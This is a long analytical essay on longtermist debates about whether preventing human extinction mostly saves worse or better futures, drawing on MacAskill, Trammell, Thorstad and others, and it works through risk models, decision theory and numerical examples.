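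Poor coordination is probably the most general of these. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that many extinction risks, and perhaps all, involve a collective action problem, in which each party does what suits it best and the result is bad for everyone. Nuclear disarmament fails for this reason. Even protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes is a global public good, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others. This weakens Trammell's contrast a little, because although asteroids hit well-run and badly run worlds equally often, the badly run ones are less likely to have built a defence.

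If humanity survives, the same failure to coordinate could let competition take the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future. The rise of agriculture is a possible precedent. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of farmland fed more people, so farming societies tended to win fights over land. In the distant future, digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might evolve to be better at their jobs. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might even lose the capacity for conscious experience because it gave them no economic advantage. Such an outcome could last indefinitely if technology stopped advancing, because no new invention would then change which practices succeed.

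Assadi doesn't assume that an evolutionary future would be bad, and leaves that question for later work. This is a gap in Trammell's argument, though perhaps not a large one, because if nobody can steer towards a good future, a civilisation would need some luck to reach one.

Bad leaders are another possible cause. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, conjecture that leaders with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, sadistic or manipulative personalities make great-power war and arms races more likely, and behave recklessly in situations like the Cuban Missile Crisis. If they ran an advanced AI project, such leaders would be more likely to ignore warning signs. The same leaders also tend to increase corruption and censorship and to weaken public institutions, and one of them might eventually establish a permanent global dictatorship.

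Althaus and Baumann call the evidence for these connections fairly weak. They cite a study in which US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force, which supports one step of the argument. But they warn that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. Even if the connections are real, leaders die, and their long-run influence is hard to predict. The Second World War, for instance, may have made the world more stable by leading to the United Nations. A leader's character would matter most for the far future if advanced technology allowed that leader to rule permanently.

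Weak institutions raise extinction risk, since a government that can't inspect laboratories or act on a warning is less likely to stop a lethal pandemic. MacAskill and Trammell point out that a single company, foundation or country can still reduce the risk by stockpiling protective equipment, building bunkers or investing in research on AI safety. But most of the obvious ways to settle what rights AI systems should have, or who should control resources in space, require regulation, which often has to be international. Private efforts can therefore make up for weak institutions much more easily in preventing extinction than in deciding what happens afterwards. This is some of the best support for the view. If private efforts mostly prevent the extinctions that governments would have failed to prevent, the worlds they save will mostly have governments that are also bad at settling these later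 questions.

Conflict can also come from ideology. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics by their absolute certainty, division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and willingness to use any means. Fanatics see compromise as betrayal and overrate their chances of winning, so disputes with them are more likely to end in war. If they kept power in the long run, they would try to lock in their present values, and they might reject almost every possible future as immoral, including ones full of flourishing people. The essay attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors, though many of its classifications are uncertain. None of those atrocities came close to killing everyone, so this figure is only indirect evidence about extinction.

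The essay also offers a reason why a war might be more informative than an asteroid. Intentional killing reveals what people want for its own sake, while deaths from disease and accidents reveal little about that. As technology gives people more control over the world, their wants will determine more of what happens. If this is right, a war that somebody narrowly prevented is evidence about motives that could still shape events in the far future. (Some nuclear risk comes from accidents, and Trammell conceded that this weakens his contrast.)

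### What has to be true

For these considerations to reduce the value of prevention, three things have to be true:

1. Some condition raises the risk of extinction and also lowers the value of the future if humanity survives.
2. That condition, or the damage it does, lasts long enough to shape the far future.
3. The effort removes more percentage points of risk in worlds where the condition holds.

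The shared condition also has to be something we are unsure about, such as whether competition between states is a passing problem or one that humanity will never solve.

In the two-state example, the discount depends heavily on how long the condition lasts. Suppose that in half of all worlds the difference between well-run and badly-run disappears after the danger has passed, and that flourishing in these worlds then averages 10%. Flourishing across all the saved worlds then averages about 6% instead of 1.9%, and the discount shrinks from a factor of five to 1.7. If the difference disappears in nine worlds out of ten, prevention loses only about 8% of its value.

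However, a bad condition wouldn't have to last for millions of years by itself. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a lock-in of values, institutions and the distribution of resources might happen this century and could shape civilisation indefinitely. Althaus and Baumann quote a related remark that MacAskill made in 2020 about fascism and Stalinism. An ideology that would not last forever on its own only needs to survive until some event makes it permanent. The shared-cause argument is therefore most plausible when the danger and the lock-in come close together, for instance if the same AI systems that could kill everyone could also let whoever controls them fix the rules for good. It is less plausible for a danger that comes centuries before any lock-in, because institutions would have time to improve.

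People have more power over where an effort succeeds than over the other requirements. An effort that works "upstream", by making people more cooperative in general, prevents extinction only if people do become more cooperative, which is a good sign for the future. Trammell raised this possibility in his post but did not settle how good a sign it is. In the comments, he said that moral circle expansion, or persuading people to care about more kinds of beings, disproportionately saves "good worlds" because it would reduce existential risk only by succeeding in other ways first.

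Trammell also asked whether people should treat their own decision to work on prevention as evidence about the future. One reader thought they should, because if people today choose to restrain malicious actors, people in future probably will too. This would count in favour of prevention under evidential decision theory, which values an act partly for what it indicates about the world, but not under causal decision theory, which values an act only for what it brings about. The two theories could therefore give different verdicts on an effort that is likely to do harm if it succeeds but is also a sign of a better world. Trammell declined to take a side. The evidence is probably slight anyway, because anyone weighing the decision already knows that some people care about the problem.

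Lukas Gloor, commenting on *Which World Gets Saved* in January 2022, reported using its reasoning in many places to choose between ways to improve the long-term future, but wasn't sure that it ever led to useful conclusions. Gloor's most concrete suggestion concerns AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alignment research matters most if the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. In those worlds, some people would build misaligned systems if the research weren't done, so Gloor proposes combining it with efforts to spread a safety mindset and to build leading coalitions of careful research teams. Like the bioterrorism example, this suggestion uses the inference to choose among methods of prevention without estimating how good the saved future would be.

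Gloor also objected that the argument is useful only to people who start out very uncertain, and that such people are badly placed to have much impact. The arithmetic partly supports this, since the discount under a proportional reduction is largest when people are most unsure how high the risk is.

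## The view that the link is weak or runs the other way

A high near-term risk of extinction makes the world less valuable to save only if it is a sign of a poor long-run future. Several writers think it is a weak sign at best, and in some cases it might even be a sign of a better future.

### General facts about the future

One commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* guessed that we don't need to think much about which world we save, because the value of the long-run future depends mostly on general facts. Agents tend to seek things that make them happier. Physics may allow enormous satisfaction. Pain is probably no easier to create than pleasure, and a society will probably devote more effort to recreation and rewards than to retribution and torture. These facts hold whether or not engineered viruses are easy to make, so on this view V would be about the same in safe and dangerous worlds,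 and the covariance would be close to zero.

Trammell thought it entirely plausible that a full analysis would support this conclusion. But until somebody has done that analysis, he thought it better to work through the considerations than to assume the answer, unless one is very confident or thinks doom is very near. He agreed with a later suggestion that, even if doom is near, a few people should think about the philosophy while most work to prevent the catastrophes that would end such thinking.

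How much general facts weaken the link depends on how they combine with the state of a particular world. In MacAskill and Trammell's example, a well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing of 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and Flourishing of 1%. If human motives guarantee every surviving civilisation another 50 points of Flourishing, however badly it is run, the two futures are worth 69% and 51%. With a proportional reduction in risk, saved worlds then average about 52%, compared with 60% for all worlds, so the discount nearly disappears.

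Suppose instead that physics allows ten times as much happiness as we had thought. Both futures become ten times as valuable, so a saved world is still worth only a fifth of an average one. Uncertainty about physics would weaken the correlation between risk and value, but it would also increase the spread of V by just enough to leave the discount unchanged. The commenter's point about what agents seek is therefore more relevant than the point about what physics allows. But even that point is incomplete, because agents who pursue their own happiness may do little for animals or digital minds that have no power, and whose welfare could depend a lot on institutions.

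### Whether people and institutions can change

Another commenter on Trammell's post objects that it treats human nature as fixed. One person's being about to start a nuclear war may reveal little about how people in general behave, because behaviour depends heavily on circumstances and varies between people. People might also be able to deliberately change even universal tendencies. The commenter cites research in which culture affected even people's susceptibility to optical illusions, and thinks social scientists could plausibly develop very successful ways to reduce violence within a decade. Over centuries, people could change far more, perhaps by altering human biology.

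A third reader pointed out that Steven Pinker himself attributes the historical decline in violence mainly to social developments, such as trade networks and the growing power of women, rather than to any change in our violent instincts. If he is right, lasting peace doesn't require human nature to improve.

The commenter who raised the objection explained it with an analogy from a podcast. Humanity may not yet be mature enough for some of the technologies it will soon have, much as we might trust a child with scissors but not with an assault rifle. On this analogy, giving Trammell's argument too much weight would be a bit like letting the child keep the rifle on the grounds that, if something goes wrong, the child would always have been reckless anyway.

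Trammell accepted this as a good argument against relying on his example of war, but replied that the example only illustrated a more general point, and that the value of a saved world could also depend on beliefs about technological development or many other things. The commenter answered that most of these depend largely on psychology. Physics may limit what technology can do, but people decide whether to use it well, and bad institutions result from psychology, history and circumstances, which can all change.

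The analogy is a good reason not to give up on a dangerous world, since reckless children often become careful adults. But they might still turn out worse on average than careful children, and the link only requires a difference on average. A child also has parents who can take the gun away and teach better habits, whereas humanity has no one to do this for it. A world that can't control its weapons may be bad at reforming itself too.

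*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the related point that we can't assume later generations will avoid futures full of suffering, because if the world is heading for such a future, things are already going wrong. In the two-state example, if half of the badly-run worlds became well-run once the danger had passed, the discount would shrink from a factor of five to 1.4. If only one in ten did, it would still be about three. The objection therefore requires reform to be common in the dangerous worlds, not just on average.

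### Accidents and luck

Sometimes we can learn little from a near-disaster, even about the present. Trammell conceded this in part when faced with the objection that much nuclear risk comes from accidents, agreeing that reducing it may not be very different from deflecting asteroids. But he maintained that an organisation still saves violent worlds disproportionately if any of its work prevents deliberate wars.

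To see the objection in an extreme case, suppose that humanity's survival depends entirely on one AI training run, whose outcome depends on the random numbers the system starts with. One draw in a hundred leads to a safe system and the rest lead to extinction, so the risk is 99%. The lucky worlds are otherwise just like the unlucky ones, so an unlucky world, if rescued, would have the same future as the lucky ones. Since the risk is 99% in every possible world, it can't be correlated with anything.

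Most real hazards combine luck and bad management. If half of the average 20% risk in the two-state example came from luck that threatened both states equally, the risks would be 11% and 29% instead of 2% and 38%. The average Flourishing of saved worlds would rise from 1.9% to about 6%, and the discount would shrink to a factor of 1.7.

Still, a badly managed world is more vulnerable to bad luck. A careful civilisation would avoid letting its survival depend on one AI training run, and would organise its nuclear forces so that a false alarm was unlikely to start a war. An accident is therefore some evidence of a poor future, though weaker evidence than a deliberate attack.

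Extinction risk could also depend on luck in how easy dangerous technologies are to make. Another comment on Trammell's post mentions Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which is roughly that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has much stronger policing and global governance. In one of his thought experiments, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. This would be a fact of physics, so a world in danger because of it might be as decent and well governed as any other. Its future could still be worse if it could survive only through constant surveillance or under a single world authority.

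### Convergence on a near-best future

If almost every civilisation that survives reaches a near-best future, V barely varies and the covariance is close to zero, however much the risk varies. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines this possibility as part of its case against Dichotomy, the hypothesis that the future's value will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, one near zero and the other very high, and that nothing we do can move it outside them. If Dichotomy were true, Maxipok would be a good guide.

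Even if Dichotomy is true, dangerous worlds that survive might be less likely than safe ones to reach the high cluster, so the link could remain. It disappears only if safe and dangerous worlds that survive are about equally likely to reach that cluster, for instance because nearly all of them do. The essay considers three possible justifications for Dichotomy, with different implications for the link.

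One argument for this view is that good futures have a wide basin of attraction, meaning that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might be drawn towards achieving 90%. An economic argument supports this. As people become enormously rich, the benefit of spending more on themselves falls much faster than the appeal of spending on moral goals. So even people with only a weak concern for morality would eventually spend almost everything on moral goals.

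*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that some selfish desires, such as wanting to live as long as possible, have no natural limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, they can compete for any amount of resources. People might also pursue mistaken moral goals, such as building endless temples to a favoured god. A permanent dictator who expected moral arguments to be persuasive could avoid hearing them.

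A basin could even strengthen the link. If a civilisation just inside its edge would achieve nearly everything and one just outside almost nothing, a small difference in competence between safe and dangerous worlds could make a very large difference to their futures. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives the example of institutions that work just well enough to create trust, which then helps people improve the institutions. The essay says survival and flourishing are likely to be correlated, because competent civilisations are probably better at both.

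Another possible justification is that there is an upper limit on how valuable a future can be. If the limit is low enough, many different futures would come close to it. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate, MacAskill calls this the easiest way to make a near-best future very likely if humanity survives. He imagines a large, very happy and peaceful society that never leaves the solar system, although about 10²² stars are within reach. If value were proportional to size, it would be better to trade that society for near-certain extinction and a one-in-10²² chance of an ideal society around all those stars. MacAskill finds this very hard to believe, though he thinks the alternatives have serious problems too.

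For this to support convergence, the limit has to be low enough that most futures come close to it, but high enough that the world hasn't nearly reached it already. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, because a hell ten times as large seems roughly ten times as bad. If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, V depends mainly on the chance of a terrible future, and this chance could differ a lot between safe and dangerous worlds.

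The remaining justification is that the best use of resources is far better than almost any other likely use, which the essay defines as more than a thousand times better. The evidence is mixed. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and in informal polls people generally refused a 50% risk of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. The essay leaves the question open. Even a large gap between the best use and the rest wouldn't weaken the link, because V would then depend mainly on how likely people were to choose the best use, and they could easily be less likely to choose it in a badly run world.

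*Beyond Existential Risk* also raises two general objections to Dichotomy. First, different groups might divide up space, with some pursuing what is best and others not, so the future could achieve any fraction of its potential. Second, we are unsure whether Dichotomy is true, and averaging a two-peaked distribution with a spread-out one gives a distribution that is no longer sharply divided.

These objections make Maxipok less plausible, but uncertainty about convergence can still make the link much weaker. Suppose that being well-run multiplies the odds of flourishing by ten, and that we don't know how hard flourishing is. (This adapts a model from Forethought, in which a unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same amount however hard the problem is.) With risks of 2% and 38% and a proportional reduction, the results are:

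| How hard flourishing is | Chance if badly-run | Chance if well-run | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 0.1% | 1% | 3.8 times |
| Middling | 25% | 77% | 1.8 times |
| Very easy | 99% | 99.9% | almost none |

Forethought's best guess is that a surviving civilisation like ours has a close to zero chance of flourishing. The essay gives roughly a 10% probability to a middling chance and a little to a chance close to one. With rough weights of 85%, 10% and 5% for the three rows, the average chance of flourishing is about 10.5%, and in saved worlds it is about 7.8%. The discount is only a factor of 1.3, even though the average is close to MacAskill and Trammell's 10% and the risks are the same as theirs.

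The discount is small because most of the expected value comes from the middling and easy cases, where being badly run does less harm. This assumes that the difficulty of flourishing is unrelated to risk, and the tenfold difference in odds is invented. But it shows that someone can expect a near-best future to be unlikely and still think the discount is modest.

### Whether present conditions wash out

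The link would also be weak if the state of the world today had no lasting effects, whether or not civilisations converge on something good. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the term "persistence skepticism" for the view that the effects of everything short of extinction, even world wars and global dictatorships, eventually disappear. If so, a civilisation's distant future wouldn't depend on how badly it was run in the century when it nearly went extinct.

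The essay rejects this view on the grounds that a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly everything people can, could cause one. Unlike human officials, AI systems can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and compare themselves with earlier versions to check that their goals haven't changed, so they might be able to enforce a constitution indefinitely. Space settlement could also cause a lock-in. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them for good.

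In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen said it was natural to worry that efforts to improve values and institutions would have no lasting effect unless there is a lock-in. MacAskill considered a lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely. Even on Mogensen's view, the link could still hold. If extinction and lock-in each had a 10% chance this century, for example, then in a tenth of possible worlds the long-run future could depend heavily on who was in power at the time of the lock-in.

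A temporary condition can also lead to a permanent one in stages. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who is secure for only ten years, uses that time to gain another twenty, and by then has AGI. So anyone who thinks the effects of present conditions fade over time has to think that bad governments usually fall before they have a chance to make themselves permanent.

### More capability from less computation

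The objections so far would only weaken the link, but MacAskill and Trammell, who think that dangerous worlds are generally worse, also describe a case in which it runs the other way. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get out of a given amount of computation. If they could get a great deal, AI systems will probably become dangerous sooner, which makes an AI takeover more likely. But a civilisation that survives could also create more value with each unit of computation. An effort that prevents a takeover is therefore more likely to have done so in a world with a richer potential future.

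In a made-up example, two worlds are equally likely. In one, algorithms can be very efficient, the extinction risk is 30% and a surviving future is worth 3. In the other, they can't, the risk is 10% and a surviving future is worth 1. The usual calculation of the value of removing all the risk is the average risk (20%) times the average value of a surviving future (2), or 0.4. The true value is half of 0.3 × 3 plus half of 0.1 × 1, or 0.5, which is 25% higher. The difference arises because three-quarters of the worlds saved are ones with efficient algorithms, where the future is worth more.

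MacAskill and Trammell think this argument is weaker than the one about badly run worlds, mainly because they are unsure how strongly algorithmic efficiency correlates with either takeover risk or the value of the future. They acknowledge that this is debatable.

Both correlations are open to doubt. People might respond to faster progress with more caution, which would offset some of the extra risk. And an algorithm that solves problems with less computation doesn't necessarily produce happiness with less, because problem-solving and happiness may depend on different things. The argument also requires value to keep growing with a civilisation's capacity. If value has a low upper limit, a future with three times the capacity might be hardly any better.

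The two arguments can both be right, since a world can have efficient algorithms and bad government. Their effects multiply if algorithmic efficiency is unrelated to how well-run the world is and changes risk and value by the same proportions in both states. With MacAskill and Trammell's figures for the two states, the 25% bonus then reduces the discount only from a factor of 5.3 to 4.2. But with the weaker correlation of −0.3 considered earlier, which gave a discount of 1.3, a saved world would be worth about 95% of an average one. MacAskill and Trammell's preference for the pessimistic argument therefore matters much less if bad government and danger are only moderately linked.

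A higher risk of extinction might also go with a better long-run future because some of the things that keep a world safe could make its future worse. Forethought lists a narrowly prescriptive world government and draconian limits on exploration and ambition among the things that could rule out a flourishing future. A society with these features might have a very low risk of extinction. If many of the safest worlds were like this, a somewhat riskier world that was still open to new ideas could have a better future on average.

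### Efforts that make people more cooperative

Even if dangerous worlds are usually worse, some efforts to reduce the risk can save worlds that are better than average. As Trammell said of moral circle expansion, a campaign that reduces the risk only by changing how people behave will save only worlds in which people did change.

How much better these worlds are depends on whether the campaign changes them or only succeeds where things were already going well. Suppose it has a 40% chance of success in a well-run world and a 5% chance in a badly-run one, and that success halves the risk of catastrophe. About 70% of the worlds it saves are still badly run, because those worlds face far more catastrophes. If success has no other effect on the future, saved worlds have average Flourishing of about 6.3%. That is over three times the 1.9% from a proportional reduction, but still below the average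 of 10%.

Now suppose that a successful campaign also makes a badly-run world permanently well-run. Every saved world then has Flourishing of 19%, almost twice the average. The campaign would also improve badly-run worlds that were going to survive anyway. Most of the extra value in this example therefore comes from making badly-run worlds well-run, and relatively little comes from the campaign working better in worlds that are already well-run.

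Forethought recommends that people choosing between ways to improve the odds of survival plan as though the future will go well if humanity survives. It distinguishes "optimistic" interventions, which work best where flourishing is likely, from "pessimistic" ones, which work best where it is unlikely. An optimistic intervention can be the better choice even if it prevents fewer catastrophes. In the two-state example, cutting the risk in the well-run state from 2% to 1.6% lowers the average risk by only 0.2 percentage points, but it is worth twice as much as a proportional reduction that lowers the average risk by 1 point.

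### One's own choice as evidence

If a successful campaign is a good sign about the world, perhaps the decision to launch it is too. That would count in favour of launching it under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory. As Trammell pointed out, the two theories can therefore differ on whether to make an effort that does harm but is a sign of a better world.

For example, suppose that people in general are equally likely to be caring or indifferent, and that the future is worth 60 if they are caring and 20 if they are indifferent. Your effort to prevent extinction would lower that value by 1 either way. Suppose also that you should be 55% confident that people are caring if you make the effort, and 45% confident if you don't.

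| Decision theory | Expected value if you act | Expected value if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 41 | 38 |
| Causal | 39 | 40 |

The evidential figures differ because the act is a sign of a better world. The causal figures use the same 50% probability in both columns because acting can't change what people were already like. Only the harm counts in that calculation.

The disagreement depends on the decision being fairly strong evidence. Here, evidential decision theory also implies that you shouldn't act unless acting would make you at least 2.5 percentage points more confident that people are caring than not acting would. Someone who already knows their own motives well may learn much less than that from their decision. The decision might instead be evidence of a dangerous world, because people are more likely to work on preventing extinction when the danger is obvious.

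Lukas Gloor, commenting on *Which World Gets Saved*, wondered whether it was "a bit fishy" to imagine only the worlds where one's own contribution makes the difference. But the main argument about saved worlds doesn't depend on evidential decision theory. Its calculation uses the probabilities one had before deciding, so a causal decision theorist can accept every step. If a vaccine programme would mostly prevent extinctions in badly run worlds, that counts against it under both theories. They differ only over whether deciding to fund the programme should also make us more hopeful about the world we live in.

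## Whether high risk now means high risk later

The simplest way a world saved from extinction could turn out badly is by dying out soon afterwards, however good life is in the meantime. How much a high risk today weakens the case for preventing extinction therefore depends partly on how long the risk stays high.

### A model with constant risk

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes a model from Ord and Adamczewski and calls it the Simple Model. It assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, that the probability of extinction, r, is the same in every century, and that nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving two centuries is then (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on, which gives

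value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4v, or four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries as it was. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which add up to v/r. So

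gain = f × r × v/r = fv

Removing a tenth of the risk gains 0.1v whatever the value of r, because r cancels out. If r is 20%, the chance of survival rises by two percentage points, and survival is worth 5v. If r is 0.1%, the chance rises by a hundredth of a percentage point, but survival is worth 1,000v.

Thorstad points out that the value of reducing the risk by a given proportion therefore doesn't depend on how high the risk is, and that no effort confined to this century can be worth more than v. Removing a trillionth of the risk is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, which might be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty.

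The usual calculation greatly overstates the gain here if we don't know r. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.1% in every century or 20% in every century. The average risk is 10.05% and the average value of surviving this century is 502.5v, so multiplying the averages gives a gain of about 50fv. But the gain is fv at either level of risk, so the expected gain is also fv.

The whole difference comes from the covariance between risk and value. In this model the value of survival is v/r, so the more dangerous world always has the shorter future. About 99.5% of the extinctions that the effort prevents would have happened in the dangerous world, but about 99.5% of the average value of survival comes from the safe one. Multiplying the averages overstates the benefit of the effort because it values every prevented extinction at the average, when nearly all of them would preserve only the dangerous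 world's shorter future.

An equal reduction in both worlds would avoid the problem, as before. Lowering the risk by 0.05 percentage points in each world is worth 0.25v, about fifty times as much as a proportional reduction that lowers the average risk by the same amount. But it would halve the risk in the safe world and cut it by only 1/400 in the dangerous one, and few real methods would work like that.

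Published estimates can contain the same error. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. They assumed that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ years of life, equivalent to a population of ten billion surviving for another million years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that this ignores every other danger, and adds in a footnote that the number of catastrophes and the number of lives at stake must be modelled together because they are strongly inversely correlated. If the total risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect about five centuries of life after surviving this one, instead of ten thousand. For a programme that works for one century, the most favourable cost estimate then rises from 12.5 cents to $250 per year of life saved, compared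 with Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

### Growing value and lasting reductions

The assumption that every century is equally valuable is implausible, since later centuries could have more people living better lives. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad lets the value of a century grow over time. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one (linear growth), removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains fv/r. If it is worth a hundred times as much (quadratic growth), the gain is fv(2 − r)/r². Cubic growth, which would make it worth a thousand times as much, could happen if humanity settled space in all directions at a steady speed. These are the gains from removing a tenth of this century's risk:

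| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth in the value of future centuries makes reducing extinction risk more valuable at every level of risk. It adds much more value when the risk is low, because when the risk is high, humanity probably dies out before the most valuable centuries arrive. With quadratic growth, someone who thinks the risk is 0.2% should value the same proportional reduction about 11,000 times as much as someone who thinks it is 20%.

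Even if humanity expands rapidly, the later risk therefore has to be low. Thorstad discusses a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity begins settling the stars after a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. With Tarsney's figures, spending a million dollars on survival does more good than spending it on global health only if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad calculates that the risk has to be below about 0.15% per century if each colony takes a thousand years to mature before sending out settlers.

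Perhaps an effort could also reduce the risk in later centuries. In the Simple Model, eliminating all risk for the next N centuries gains only Nv, because the danger resumes afterwards. Removing a fraction f of the risk in every future century gains

f/(1 − f) × v/r

At a risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth about 0.56v, and a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45v. In this formula, prevention has enormous value only if it removes nearly all the risk forever, and it is hard to see how anything people do today could achieve that.

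### The time of perils

Prevention is worth far more if the danger goes away without any further effort on our part. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations invent technologies that could destroy them, and that some learn to control these technologies and pass safely through the "time of perils". In Thorstad's version, the risk is r in each of the next N centuries and then falls to a lower level, q, for good. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains

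fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

The first part is the extra value during the dangerous period, which is never more than fv. The second is the extra chance of getting through that period, multiplied by the value of the safe future. With r at 20%, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains:

| Later risk per century (q) | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
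|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

(A sentence in *High risk, low reward* gives 160v for a two-century danger with a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16v.)

Surviving a dangerous period is worth a great deal only if the period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a great deal on surviving, because they will probably have a long life if they make it through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

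Thorstad concludes that a high risk undermines the claim that prevention has astronomical value unless the time of perils is real. People who try to persuade others to work on the risk by arguing that it is high may be helping their opponents. But if the danger is short, a high risk makes prevention more valuable. The second part of the formula is largest when r equals 1/N, so if the danger lasts two centuries, a proportional reduction becomes more valuable as the risk rises to about 50%, then less valuable beyond that. If only this century is dangerous, there is no such peak.

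A time of perils is only one of many possible patterns. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* examines twenty combinations of risk and value over time. The full report, Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, uses the general formula

value of the future = sum over all years t of (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₜ) × vₜ

where each year has its own risk and its own value. The value of prevention is finite in all twenty cases, and it is vast only in some of them.

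One case extends the time of perils to several "Great Filters", or periods of unusually high risk. This is more plausible than a single dangerous period, since people may keep inventing dangerous things. A few later filters weaken the case for prevention less than one might expect. If humanity has to get through ten more filters after this one, each with a 20% risk, it has an 11% chance of reaching the safe period, so the expected value of that period falls by a factor of nine. If the filters never end, nearly all the value disappears.

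Muñoz Morán also varies how long an effort keeps the risk down. A law restricting the computing power used for AI might last five years, until the next government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might last for thousands. In one worked example, the risk is about 20% over the next century and 0.01% per year after that, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years is worth about 29 years of human life at its present value. Halving it for fifty years is worth about ten times as much, but halving it for five hundred is worth only about 2.4 times as much as halving it for fifty, because the risk is much lower after the first century. If the risk never fell, the five-year effort would be worth about two and a half years.

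### Whether the danger will pass

People who think the present risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad replies that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects the risk to fall needs to explain why.

The usual explanation for why risk would fall is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes it will acquire civilisational virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad finds that the idea lacks detail and doubts that any of these virtues would reduce risk enough. A country with a twentieth of the world's people bears a twentieth of the loss if everyone dies, so uniting it with the rest of the world could make prevention at most twenty times as important to its government. Even if that cut the risk twentyfold, from 20% to 1% per century, the table above shows that prevention would still have only modest value.

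Space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligent AI that had taken over the Earth. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years, and if the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of lasting two thousand years.

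The risk also has to stay low. Thorstad describes keeping it low as a coordination problem between generations, since each generation bears only a small part of the harm of extinction and has little power over the next. If people are careless for one century and the risk is 10%, that adds as much risk as 100,000 centuries with a one-in-a-million risk each.

These are good objections to assuming that the danger will pass, but the past gives us little reason to assume that it will last. Homo sapiens has existed for about 3,000 centuries, and at a constant risk of 20% per century, its chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in 10²⁹⁰. (Nobody would be around to notice if it had died out, but surviving that long is still very hard to explain by luck.) *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate, based on natural catastrophes and the survival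 of other mammals, that the natural risk is below 1 in 870,000 per year. Anyone who puts this century's risk at 20% therefore already believes that the risk has risen more than a thousandfold. The claim that it will now stay high needs an argument as much as the claim that it will fall.

Risk is not necessarily as likely to fall as to stay high. If large changes in risk are rare, the best guess after one may be that the new level will last. Even if risk does fall, it has to fall soon and by a large amount to make much difference to the long-run future.

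*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad, makes a different objection, that a constant rate is a poor guide to the distant future. It starts from the extinction risk of 0.1% per year used in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. That rate gives humanity about a 90% chance of lasting a century, which seems reasonable, but less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years, which seems far too low. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. If Stern's rate and a rate ten times lower are equally likely, the chance of lasting ten thousand years is about 18%. If humanity does last that long, the lower rate is almost certainly the true one, because humanity would very probably have died out at the higher rate.

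This is right about the length of the future, but it strengthens the case for prevention less than it seems to. If the risk is constant in each possible world and we are only unsure what it is, a proportional reduction still gains fv in every world. The average future is long because of worlds where the risk was already low.

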